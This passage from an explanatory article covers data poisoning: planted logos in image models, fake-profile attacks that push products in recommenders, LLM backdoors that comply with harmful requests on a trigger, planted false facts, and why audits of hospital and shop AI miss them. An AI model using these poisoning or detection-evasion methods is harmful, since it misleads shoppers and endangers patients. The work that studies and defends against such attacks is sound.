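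Tying the logo to one kind of object made the attack far more efficient. When the researchers put it only on backpacks, the logo appeared in 48.5% of the test images at a poisoning rate of 5%, and in 8.5% at a rate of 1%. The word "backpack" works as a trigger, but customers use it all the time, so the seller loses little by relying on it.

Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a real brand in *What's Pulling the Strings?* They took 125 pictures of Pepsi with captions that said only "cola," copied them to make 500, and mixed them with 100,000 ordinary captioned images, so about 0.5% of the data was poisoned. They fine-tuned another open model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on the mixture and asked it for pictures of cola. A clearly recognizable Pepsi logo appeared in 3.4% of the pictures after four passes through the data, 29.0% after six and 54.8% after ten.

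Pictures of cola must have been rare among the 100,000, so few other examples could counteract the 500 poisoned ones, as with the hospital's rare drug. In a separate test of the original model, none of 160 pictures of a girl drinking cola showed a recognizable logo, so the fine-tuning almost certainly caused the change. Testing a copy fine-tuned on the clean images alone would have shown whether the poisoned images were responsible.

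However, a brand's frequent appearance doesn't prove poisoning, because a model can learn to favor it from ordinary web images, which are full of famous products. Chang and colleagues also inspected 79,200 pictures from nine ordinary image models by hand. Where logos appeared, one brand usually accounted for more than 73% of them, and it was often the market leader. The newest version of Stable Diffusion they tested put a recognizable logo in 73.8% of its cola pictures. Asking for a picture "without brand" didn't reliably reduce logos and sometimes made them more common.

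When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures generated by a poisoned one, the second model also produced the logo. If a company got its logo into one popular model, the logo could therefore spread to others whose developers never used the original dataset.

### Why readers rarely notice

A clinician can check a dose against a guideline, but a shopper has no similar reference for which cleaning brush a shop's chatbot should recommend. If the chatbot recommends brush B and it works, the answer is useful, and a shopper who would have preferred brush A can attribute the difference to taste. The chatbot can also give sensible reasons for a planted preference, some of which may be true.

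Many automatic checks miss poisoned examples that are accurate. Chang and colleagues built a tool that looks for mismatches between training images and their captions. It caught every image in two other kinds of poisoning attack, but it couldn't filter out the Pepsi pictures, because Pepsi is a cola and the pictures matched their captions.

Researchers tend to sound more certain than the evidence allows about how often people miss this kind of promotion. Shu and colleagues write that users would find it hard to tell that their model was corrupted, but they based this on their own judgment of the answers and didn't test it on users. Jang and colleagues did test people, who rarely flagged the poisoned training images as manipulated when these were mixed with originals, so the dataset could pass inspection. People who were given a picture of the logo found it in the generated images fairly easily,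 but an ordinary user has no reason to look for it.

A single conversation also contains too little evidence to reveal the poisoning. Suppose poisoning raises the share of the shop chatbot's answers that mention brush B from 10% to 20%. Someone would need about 200 answers from the poisoned chatbot and 200 from a clean copy to have a good chance of showing that the difference wasn't luck. A shopper sees one or two answers and has no clean copy to compare them with.

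## How do fake users and fake purchases push a product in a recommender?

An online shop usually uses a recommender system, not a chatbot, to decide what to show each customer. A seller can influence the recommender with fake profiles, without writing anything persuasive. Researchers have studied this kind of data poisoning for more than 20 years, usually calling it "shilling," after the shills who pose as satisfied customers.

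In the earlier brush example, the shop only counted which products customers bought together, so every visitor to the grinder's page saw the same suggestion. Most large shops personalize their suggestions, so fake profiles have to work a little differently there.

### Predicting from similar users

Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the behavior of other users. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, trace the automated version to a 1994 method by Resnick and colleagues. It finds users whose past ratings resemble yours and assumes that you will like what they liked. The predicted rating of item *i* by user *u* is

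*p*(*u*, *i*) = *r̄*(*u*) + Σ *s*(*u*, *v*) × (*r*(*v*, *i*) − *r̄*(*v*)) / Σ |*s*(*u*, *v*)|,

where the sums run over the neighbors *v* who have rated the item. Here *r̄*(*u*) is the user's own mean rating, *r*(*v*, *i*) is a neighbor's rating of the item, and *s*(*u*, *v*) is the similarity between the two users. Subtracting each neighbor's mean allows for people who rate everything highly.

Suppose Ana has rated a grinder and a kettle, and the shop wants to show her one of two brushes. Brush B is the target item. The similarity between two users is the cosine between their lists of deviations from their own mean rating, using only the items both have rated. The similarity is 1 when the deviations follow the same pattern.

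| User | Grinder | Kettle | Brush A | Brush B | Mean | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | ? | ? | 4 | |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cleo | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Dan | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

With only the real users, Ana's predicted rating for brush A is

4 + (1 × 1 + 0.71 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 2.71 ≈ 4.74.

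For brush B it is 3.00, because all three neighbors rated that brush one point below their own average. The shop shows her brush A.

The two fake profiles rate brush B two points above their mean and brush A two points below. The prediction for brush B becomes

4 + (−1 − 0.71 − 1 + 2 + 2) / 4.71 ≈ 4.27,

while brush A drops to 3.58. Ana now sees brush B first. One fake profile would have fallen just short, with brush A still ahead by 4.00 to 3.81.

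The fake users have this influence because their ratings of the grinder and the kettle match Ana's, so the recommender treats them as people with her taste. Most people rate only a tiny fraction of a shop's products, so many items have few real ratings to outweigh the false ones.

### Matrix factorization and neural models

Many recommenders don't compare users directly. Matrix factorization, long the most widely used alternative, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. The predicted preference is

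*u* · *v* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …,

where *u* is the user's list and *v* the item's. Training adjusts all the numbers until these products come close to the recorded ratings or purchases. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, but one might come to reflect an interest in coffee and another an interest in camping.

Suppose Ana's numbers are (0.9, 0.1) and brush B, bought mostly by campers so far, has (0.1, 0.8). Her score for the brush is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. Fake accounts then buy brush B together with popular coffee products. Training has to account for these purchases too, and might change the brush's numbers to (0.6, 0.4). Ana's score rises to 0.58, and the scores of all other customers with similar numbers rise too, without the seller needing to know about any of them.

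Neural recommenders supplement or replace this multiplication with a network that can learn more complicated patterns. They still learn from the same records, so if the records falsely show that coffee drinkers buy brush B, the network can learn that false pattern just as well.

### Models that read purchases in order

Sequence models predict the next item in a customer's ordered history, much as a language model predicts the next token, so a false history can teach them that one product follows another. Suppose 40 real customers bought the grinder and then one of 20 different products, with two customers choosing each. If ten fake accounts buy the grinder and then brush B, the brush follows the grinder in 10 of 50 histories, or 20%. Each of the 20 products follows it in only 4%.

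Ten accounts are nothing compared with a shop's whole customer base, but they can dominate what happens after one particular purchase.

### The hit ratio

Researchers usually measure promotion by the hit ratio, the share of real users whose top-*k* list contains the target item:

HR@*k* = (real users with the target in their top *k*) / (all real users tested).

Lam and Riedl explain that an attack should be judged by its effect on the top of the list, because a shopper who reads ten suggestions is unaffected by a change in the 500th item's predicted rating. Earlier work had mostly measured how far an attack moved predicted ratings.

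A useful baseline is the hit ratio an item would get under random ranking, which is *k* divided by the number of items. For a top-20 list in a catalog of 20,000 products, that is 0.1%. Researchers often choose unpopular target items, so many start with a hit ratio of zero, and even a large relative increase can leave the ratio close to chance.

### From crude profiles to computed ones

Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake users to a large set of movie ratings. Practical systems give little weight to users who have rated few of the same movies, so each fake user rated every movie. Lam and Riedl didn't try to disguise these profiles, which would look odd to anyone who inspected them. They wanted to test their suspicion that operators wouldn't notice even a brute-force attack by checking the usual measures of accuracy.

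Later researchers settled on a few standard kinds of fake profile, which differ in what the account rates besides the target:

- A random profile rates items chosen at random.
- An average profile gives each item roughly its average rating, so that it resembles an ordinary user.
- A bandwagon profile rates very popular items, which many real users have also rated.
- A segment profile rates items that one group likes, such as coffee enthusiasts, in order to reach that group.

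The last kind may arouse less suspicion, as Lam and Riedl had already pointed out. An attacker does better to target people who might plausibly want the product, because a lover of classical music may question a sudden recommendation for a heavy metal album.

These profiles don't depend on the details of the shop's algorithm, but from 2016 researchers began to compute profiles for specific algorithms. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016; not the Li and colleagues who studied emergent misalignment) assumed an attacker who knows everything about the system and calculates which fake ratings best serve their goal while still resembling normal behavior. The calculation has the same nested form as the warfarin attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) applied the idea to systems that compare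 users or items directly. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) adapted it to the ranked lists that matrix factorization produces, in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*.

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on neural recommenders in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. They trained a stand-in for the target system and used it to choose which items each fake user should rate. When they added fake users equal to 5% of the user base, unpopular items in a music dataset reached 52.6 times as many real users as before.

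That figure is large because it starts from almost nothing. On MovieLens-1M, a standard collection of a million movie ratings by about 6,000 people, the same dose gave randomly chosen targets a hit ratio of 0.99%. It therefore took roughly 300 fake users to reach about 60 real ones, and the best older attack did only slightly worse. Huang and colleagues did show convincingly that the attacker doesn't need full knowledge of the ratings. An attacker who could see only 30% of them still achieved a hit ratio of 0.92%.

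### Getting by with fewer fake accounts

On a platform with a million users, 5% means 50,000 fake accounts, and even the 1% required in much of the earlier research means 10,000. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the share to 0.1% or 0.05%, which would be 1,000 or 500 accounts.

Mao and colleagues propose promoting the target through another product, which they call a trigger item. A brush that few coffee drinkers want is hard to recommend to them directly, but some other product may be easy to push. The fake accounts promote that product and also buy it together with the target, so the recommender comes to associate the two. Despite its name, the trigger item links the target to customers rather than activating the attack.

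They tested this on four public datasets: books and art supplies from Amazon, games from the Steam store, and MovieLens-1M. These are the top-20 hit ratios for matrix factorization at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The direct attack also uses fake profiles, but has no bridge. The column of interactions per item gives each dataset's number of records divided by its number of products.

| Dataset | Fake users | Interactions per item | No attack | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
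|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 10 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Art supplies | 9 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam | 15 | 34 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 3 | 233 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

The number of interactions per item helps explain how ten accounts can have any effect. The average book has only about eight interactions, so ten fake buyers can more than double the evidence about it, whereas three fake viewers add about 1% to the average movie's 233. As with the hospital's rare drug, the overall poisoning rate is a poor guide to how much poison the target item receives.

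The MovieLens results are hard to separate from chance. Mao and colleagues list a model trained without poisoned data beside each poisoning rate, and the hit ratios of these two clean models, 5.36% and 5.82%, differ by 0.46 percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, which meant a single fake user, the indirect attack reached 6.20%, only 0.38 points above the higher clean result.

The gains on books also come from only a few hits. All the nonzero hit ratios in that test are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests around 1,050 trials, so a hit ratio of 1.14% would be 12 hits. Cutting the fake users from ten to five lowered the hit ratio to 0.38%, which would be 4 hits.

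In a separate test on books, with a randomly chosen group of customers, the direct attack did better than the table suggests. At a rate of 0.1%, it reached 0.31% of the group, and the indirect attack reached 0.74%. At 0.05%, the direct attack reached 0.15% and the indirect attack 0.19%, with overlapping margins of error. The bridge seems to help at the higher rate, but it is less well supported that the bridge makes five accounts enough where direct promotion fails.

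### Recommenders that generate the next product

Some newer recommenders are language models that give each product a code of a few tokens and generate the next product's code one token at a time. Major short-video platforms already use such systems.

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) poisoned such a recommender, built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. (This is a third Zhang group, with members from universities and Meta.) They wanted it to suggest the target product to customers who had just interacted with a popular product, the trigger. The attacker can add false histories, browse the catalog and ask the recommender for suggestions, but can't see its weights or real customers' histories.

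In a preliminary test, placing the target product right after a popular one promoted it far more than making it appear more often. When 1% of the training histories were random lists ending in the target, its top-10 hit ratio for industrial products rose by only 0.1 percentage points. It rose by 43.3 points when the popular product, called the trigger, came just before the target in those lists.

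The full method also chooses what comes before the trigger, using the recommender's own suggestions as a guide. The table gives the rise in the top-10 hit ratio, in percentage points, for the full method and for the best of four simpler ones that also used the trigger:

| Dataset | Best simpler method, 0.5% | *AlignPoison*, 0.5% | Best simpler method, 1% | *AlignPoison*, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
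| Industrial products | 22.7 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

For office products, lists with random beginnings did nearly as well as carefully chosen histories at the higher dose. Doubling the dose did not improve the results for short videos.

In one example at the 0.5% rate, a customer had looked at cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper, which was the trigger. The target, a metal hose clamp, was not among the clean model's 50 saved suggestions, but the poisoned model ranked it first. One case can't show how typical this is, but the averages confirm that many customers in the same position would see the target near the top of the list.

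These numbers look far larger than those of Mao and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different groups of customers. Zhang and colleagues tested only histories that end with the trigger. If 2% of a shop's customers had just looked at the caliper, a rise of 36.7 points among them would add only about 0.7 points to the hit ratio over all customers. Reaching this small group may still suit a seller very well, since someone who has just looked at a caliper is more likely than a random visitor to want related equipment. For customers without the trigger, recommendation quality stayed stable on the two product datasets and dropped slightly on the video data.

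### Changing the product's title and pictures

Recommenders built on language models can also read product descriptions, and some use photographs. They may recommend a product that nobody has bought yet because it resembles things that customers like. A seller can therefore try to manipulate recommendations through descriptions and photographs as well as purchases.

In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a recommender that combines text, images and purchase histories. They assumed the attacker controls 0.1% of the users, who contribute product text and pictures as well as interactions, and picked targets from the least popular fifth of the catalog. The attack makes small, coordinated changes to the target's text and image, moving both toward the typical features of best-selling products in the same category.

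The target then appeared in the top 20 for 72% of test users on a clothing dataset, 58% on sports goods and 87% on toys, up from zero on all three. Older attacks that only added false interactions reached at most 13%.

To find out where the effect came from, the researchers added the parts of the attack one at a time on the clothing data. False interactions that placed the target alongside popular products reached 27% of users. Changing the images as well raised this to 42%, and changing the text independently raised it to 56%. Adjusting the text and images to fit each other raised it to 72%. These results fit Guan and colleagues' argument that a clean image normally limits the effect of suspicious text, and vice versa, so a consistent change to both removes a natural protection.

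These percentages should be treated with caution. Before the attack, the clothing model's top 20 included the item the customer actually chose next for 34% of users. That is high for a catalog of 23,033 products and suggests that the model may have ranked only a short list of candidates, where a top-20 place would be much easier to get. The researchers also used image features that a standard model had extracted in advance, and an altered photograph that a seller uploads to a real shop might not produce exactly the same features.

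Guan and colleagues assume the attacker knows which public models the recommender was built on. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider much of the access assumed in earlier studies unrealistic. Their attacker doesn't know the model or its hidden instructions, sees only 20% of the interactions and can ask the recommender a limited number of questions. The attacker uses this information to build an imitation of the recommender, uses the imitation to rewrite the target product's title in the style of products the system tends to recommend, and adds fake users equal to 2% of the number of real users.

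On a dataset of beauty products, the new attack raised the top-10 hit ratio almost fourfold, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. If the rates cover all 40,226 users, the attack used some 800 fake accounts to raise the number of people who saw a target product in their top ten from about 4 to about 16. The top-50 hit ratio reached 0.093%, roughly what a random ranking would give any single product in a catalog of 54,542. On book data, the targets never entered anyone's top ten, and an older method that only inserts punctuation into titles matched the new attack's top-50 score.

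Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that an attacker can move these recommenders' rankings even when the model and instructions are secret. The researchers conclude that the recommenders have critical security risks, but the effect was tiny, and the targets were among the least popular products in each dataset. A seller with a moderately popular product might gain more, though the study doesn't test that.

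### Would this work against a real shop?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers take a public dataset with tens of thousands of users, add false records, train a recommender and count how often the target product appears in its recommendations. A skeptic can object that real platforms have millions of users, that attackers can't see the data, and that no real customers took part in the experiments.

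The researchers have answered the complaint about access in different ways. Li and colleagues concede that complete knowledge seems extreme, but defend assuming it as a way to find out how much damage a highly motivated attacker could do. That is reasonable for a worst-case test, as long as the result isn't read as a forecast. Huang and colleagues reply that attackers can collect ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp because they are public, and Mao and colleagues make a similar point about datasets from Amazon and Steam. But many recommenders depend on private clicks and purchases, which public ratings don't include. A better reply is that, in experiments from several of these studies, attacks kept much of their effect even when they were designed with partial data or on a stand-in recommender with a different design.

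Mao and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms. It remains untested whether 500 fake accounts would achieve among a million users what five achieved on a small dataset. The number of interactions per item suggests that the answer depends on how many honest records the product already has. Even a product with very few honest records would have to compete with many more products for a place near the top.

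Offline tests also leave out obstacles that a seller would face. Mao and colleagues list the cost of opening accounts, checks for unrealistic purchase timing, and bot and fraud detection. Platforms may remove many fake profiles before training, although the detector that Huang and colleagues tried missed about 30% of their fake profiles. A real shop may also rank products by price, stock or paid placement, which these models don't include. However, sellers can get fake reviews and purchases from an established market.

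Other omissions could make the tests overstate the shop's safety. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people's own ratings moved toward the manipulated predictions they were shown. If that happens in a shop, real customers would add to the false signal after launch, and a test that trains the model only once would not measure this effect.

The case for concern is strongest for products with few genuine records and for customers who have just bought something closely related. There is much weaker evidence that a few hundred fake accounts could put an arbitrary product in front of a large platform's whole audience. Zhang and colleagues used only public data and did not attack a live service. Their attack also requires querying the recommender many times, which a platform could restrict.

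## Why do the symptoms appear only after deployment?

The researchers in these experiments knew what they had planted, so they could ask about that drug or count mentions of that product. Staff at a hospital or shop don't know where to look, so they have to find one kind of wrong answer among all their system's output. Several causes can delay that until long after launch.

### Checking answers at random

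Tests usually average over many topics, so harm on one topic barely changes the score. Checks after launch have the same weakness. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose 1% of the hospital assistant's answers are harmful, whatever the topic. Poisoning raises this to 6% on one topic, which makes up 0.1% of the questions. Staff review 500 random answers a week. The overall rate of harmful answers is now

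0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 6% = 1.005%,

so the staff should expect 5.025 harmful answers a week instead of 5. They would have to review about 24 million answers to have a good chance of showing that such a small rise wasn't luck.

Counting each topic separately works better. If a share *p* of the answers on a topic is harmful, the chance of finding at least three harmful ones among *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½*n*(*n* − 1)*p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻².

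In a sample of 71 answers on the topic, the chance of finding at least three harmful ones is 3.5% if the model is clean and 81% if it is poisoned. An exact binomial test that raises an alarm at three harmful answers therefore meets the common standard of a false-alarm rate below 5% and at least an 80% chance of catching the problem. But the weekly review finds only one answer on the topic every two weeks, so collecting about 70 takes about 140 weeks, or 2.7 years. By then, a poisoned assistant that handles 20,000 questions a week will have given about 140 more harmful answers than a clean one would have.

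A pharmacist could ask the assistant 70 questions about the topic in a day, but would first have to know which topic to choose. If the hospital tested a thousand topics this way, it would have to grade roughly 70,000 answers and investigate about 35 false alarms.

### Tests that don't contain the trigger

Asking more questions doesn't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests that lacked the trigger or had a similar-looking phrase in its place. It also scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

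A shop faces a different problem, because an ordinary product can be the trigger and customers supply it themselves. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a recommender worked this way. It takes effect only after the recommender retrains on the false histories, so the shop may have tested a clean system at launch that was poisoned later.

### Right answers, wrong decisions

Suppose the hospital picks the right topic and asks about it directly. *Misinformation Without Triggers*, by Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney, tests how much the answer reveals about the decisions that depend on it.

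In one experiment, eight open models received further training on short statements about capital cities. One copy of each model learned false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. A matched copy learned true statements in the same positions, with the same wording and training schedule. In the main comparison, the poisoned copy was trained on 1,000 false statements per country.

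For the direct test, the researchers compared how probable the model found the true and false capitals as endings to a sentence. They computed

*r* = exp(*L*₁) / (exp(*L*₀) + exp(*L*₁)),

where *L*₁ is the average log probability per token of the false capital and *L*₀ that of the true one. The model fails on a fact if *r* is above 0.5.

The decision test was a guessing game that never appeared in training. A board showed eight cities, including the true capital and the planted false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the city that best fit the answers, so the pick could change only if the model's answers changed.

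These are the averages over five training runs, in percent:

| Model | False capital in direct test, poisoned | False capital in game, clean | False capital in game, poisoned | Correct in game, clean | Correct in game, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
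| Llama-3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

The poisoned models chose the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests, but in the game they led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their matched controls. The planted belief therefore affected far fewer decisions than one would expect from the direct tests, which may seem reassuring at first.

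Part of the gap comes from the game itself, however. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false one normally wins only if at least three of those four answers favor it. The smallest poisoned model favored the false side in 42.4% of single questions. If its answers were independent, at least three of four would go wrong with probability

4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21,

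close to the 21.3% in the table. For the next larger model, the same sum gives about 3%, compared with a measured 5.6%, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the rule absorbs many errors. A clinician who asks one question and acts on the answer has no such protection.

The false capital also doesn't account for all the damage. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. When some answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, the best fit can be a third city. A poisoned medical model might likewise make wrong decisions without naming the planted drug, and a search for that drug would miss them.

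### Facts that pass the test

With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, where a case is one country in one training run. An auditor would have cleared these 15 cases, yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such games for the next larger model. On average, two clean models differed in this way in only 3 and 1.5 games, respectively.

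The facts that still passed the test were close to failing. In the smallest model, training on false data cut the average advantage of the true capital from 18.4 to 0.15 on the log scale. Per token, the odds in favor of the truth went from about 100 million to 1 down to about 7 to 6. Both results count as correct on a test that records only right or wrong. Recording the margin would have exposed the change, though the margins didn't reliably predict which countries' decisions would suffer.

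The wording of a question also affected how often a poisoned model gave false answers. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned Llama-3.1 8B for the capitals of 12 countries. When asked for only the city, it gave the false capital as its whole answer once, or six times on a looser count. When asked for a sentence, it stated the false capital for 11 of the 12. The looser count gives 17 false statements in total, and in 10 of them the model had scored the true capital higher than the false one. This may help explain how poisoned medical models keep their multiple-choice exam scores while writing harmful advice.

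The results show that direct tests can mislead in both directions. In one set of runs, for example, retraining on the true capitals restored the direct answers but not the decisions. However, the poisoning was far from stealthy, as false statements made up 21–35% of the training tokens in the runs with the two smallest models. The results therefore can't show how often a small, hidden dose would have this effect.

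### A spleen on the wrong side

The researchers also taught Qwen3.5 9B that the spleen is on the right side of the body, when it is actually on the left. The model favored the false location in all 12 direct tests. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, it scored 69.35%, compared with 69.56% for the copy trained on the true location. A similar pair of copies trained on the capital of Spain differed by 0.31 points. With 14,042 questions, neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

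Only six of those questions mention the spleen, and two of the six ask where it is. The poisoned model answered both correctly, so even an exam that covers the poisoned fact can fail to reveal the poisoning.

The original model scored 77.35%, about 8 points more than the poisoned version, but truthful training caused nearly as large a loss. A hospital that saw its score drop after an update would therefore have no reason to suspect poisoning in particular. When each question came with five worked examples, the gap between the models given poisoned and truthful training about the Spanish capital widened to 1.16 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

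### The story outlasts the number

Real misinformation is less clear-cut than a swapped capital. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for various fire offenses, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small language model (Qwen2.5 1.5B, according to the appendix) on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a much smaller share than in the game. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson.

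Models trained on false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. The effect is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain because the three poisoned runs produced 2, 5 and 8 such answers out of 12 each.

Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so an auditor searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct count of 24, while passages that gave the wrong count but described the charges correctly never led to it.

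The poisoned models also kept producing wrong decisions after they had nearly stopped answering 183. The researchers asked for the number of people charged and checked whether it exceeded 50 or 100. As training went on, wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because the models gave other large numbers. After neutral training, 68 outcomes were also wrong, so the small model was often guessing. After corrected training, 48 were wrong.

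### Errors that look like ordinary medicine

Staff can see a wrong answer and still not suspect an attack, because competent doctors often treat the same patient differently. Even on expert panels, radiologists disagree about roughly 3–5% of cases, according to Abtahi and colleagues. If a poisoned system misses one extra tumor in 200, the increase is well within that normal disagreement.

An attacker can also aim the errors at a group of patients who already receive worse care. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical X-ray system that misses pneumonia in one demographic group. Doctors might attribute the missed cases to known health disparities and not investigate further.

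Some consequences take years to appear. A dangerous drug combination may cause bleeding within days, but the harm from a badly matched organ may show up only in survival figures. The United States performs about 40,000 transplants a year, so it takes a long time to distinguish a small bias against one group from chance. Such a delay has happened before without an attacker. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race, and the adjustment delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until it was removed in 2022.

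### How long would detection take?

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly need 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and in some settings years. They worked through eight hypothetical attacks:

| System | What the attacker alters | Estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Images used for routine retraining | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Treatment assistant | Feedback on its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
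| Operating-room scheduler | Feedback on its schedules | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model shared by many hospitals | One hospital's contribution | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Software that writes up consultations | Histories told by fake patients | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Records of past transplants | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Records of past crises | More than 1 year | Low |
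| Commercial medical base model | The vendor's training data | More than 1 year | Medium |

The paper acknowledges that these figures are expert judgments about attacks nobody has documented, not data from hospitals. Its general estimates also vary, from 6–12 months in the abstract to 6–24 months in the results and 12–24 months or more in the conclusion.

Such estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. In the audit example, the delay drops from about 140 weeks to 14 if the poisoned topic makes up 1% of questions instead of 0.1%. The paper gives good reasons to expect slow detection, but its numbers are weak evidence for any particular delay.

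### Do 100 to 500 samples really suffice?

The scenarios also depend on Abtahi and colleagues' broad claim that 100–500 poisoned samples are enough. The supporting table gives success rates of 60–95%, but these are the percentages of inputs containing the trigger that produce the malicious behavior. Most of the experiments in the table used standard language or image benchmarks, not clinical data.

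Abtahi and colleagues attribute the fact that so few poisoned samples can be enough to repetition. Training typically repeats the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures. But clean samples are repeated just as often, so repetition gives the poisoned samples no advantage over clean data on the same subject.

That matters for scenarios like the X-ray reader, where the trigger is a patient's demographic group and the training data would contain many unpoisoned images from that group. In the experiments on capitals, the smallest model was also trained on 465 true statements about each targeted country. After 100 false statements, its average *r* was only 0.17, so it still clearly favored the true capitals. After 1,000, its average *r* was 0.61. With 500 false statements, slightly more than the number of true ones, the model chose the false capital in 18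 of 33 cases.

One small model can't settle the question, but these results count against applying a fixed number of samples to every clinical system.

### A recommender that learns from its own lists

A shop's recommender can turn a few fake purchases into a large lead in real sales. Suppose customers who bought a coffee grinder also bought brush A 100 times and brush B 95 times. Ten fake accounts then buy the grinder with brush B, which now leads by 105 to 100, so the shop starts suggesting it first. Each week, ten real customers buy whichever brush appears first and two buy the other, so brush B's lead grows by eight a week.

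After ten weeks, brush B leads 205 to 120. If the shop then finds and deletes the ten fake purchases, brush B still leads 195 to 120. Without the attack, brush A would have led 200 to 115.

The shop's usual measures wouldn't show anything wrong, because as many customers buy the first suggestion as before and 95% of the purchases supporting brush B are real. Each week, the evidence of the attack makes up a smaller share of the records while the effect grows.

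This is an inference, not a measured result, because most of the recommender experiments trained a model only once. The cycle would weaken if customers disliked brush B and returned it, or if the shop sometimes randomised the order of its recommendations.

Medical software could enter a similar cycle. Abtahi and colleagues point out that a program that writes up consultations may later retrain on its own notes, including those based on false histories. They offer no evidence that this has happened.

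### Harm that leaves no record

Even serious harm may never come to the attention of anyone who could recognize a pattern. In 2025, doctors reported the case of a 60-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, when he could explain what he had done, and they never recovered the conversation. The case shows how hard it is to trace an injury back to a chatbot's answer, although nothing in it points to poisoned training data.

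*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that health advice from a consumer chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the company that runs the chatbot. A doctor's advice, by contrast, is recorded in the patient's chart. When a drug causes harm, regulators can combine reports to find a pattern that no single doctor could have seen.

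Users may not notice the error. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, they may receive a diagnosis months later and never connect the delay with that conversation. DeVerna and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice, so even a rare error could affect many people.

Their paper presents an argument without measurements, so it can't show how much harm goes unnoticed. It has also not yet been peer reviewed. The bromide case became public partly because the illness was severe and unusual. A slightly worse choice between two common drugs would be much less likely to prompt a case report.

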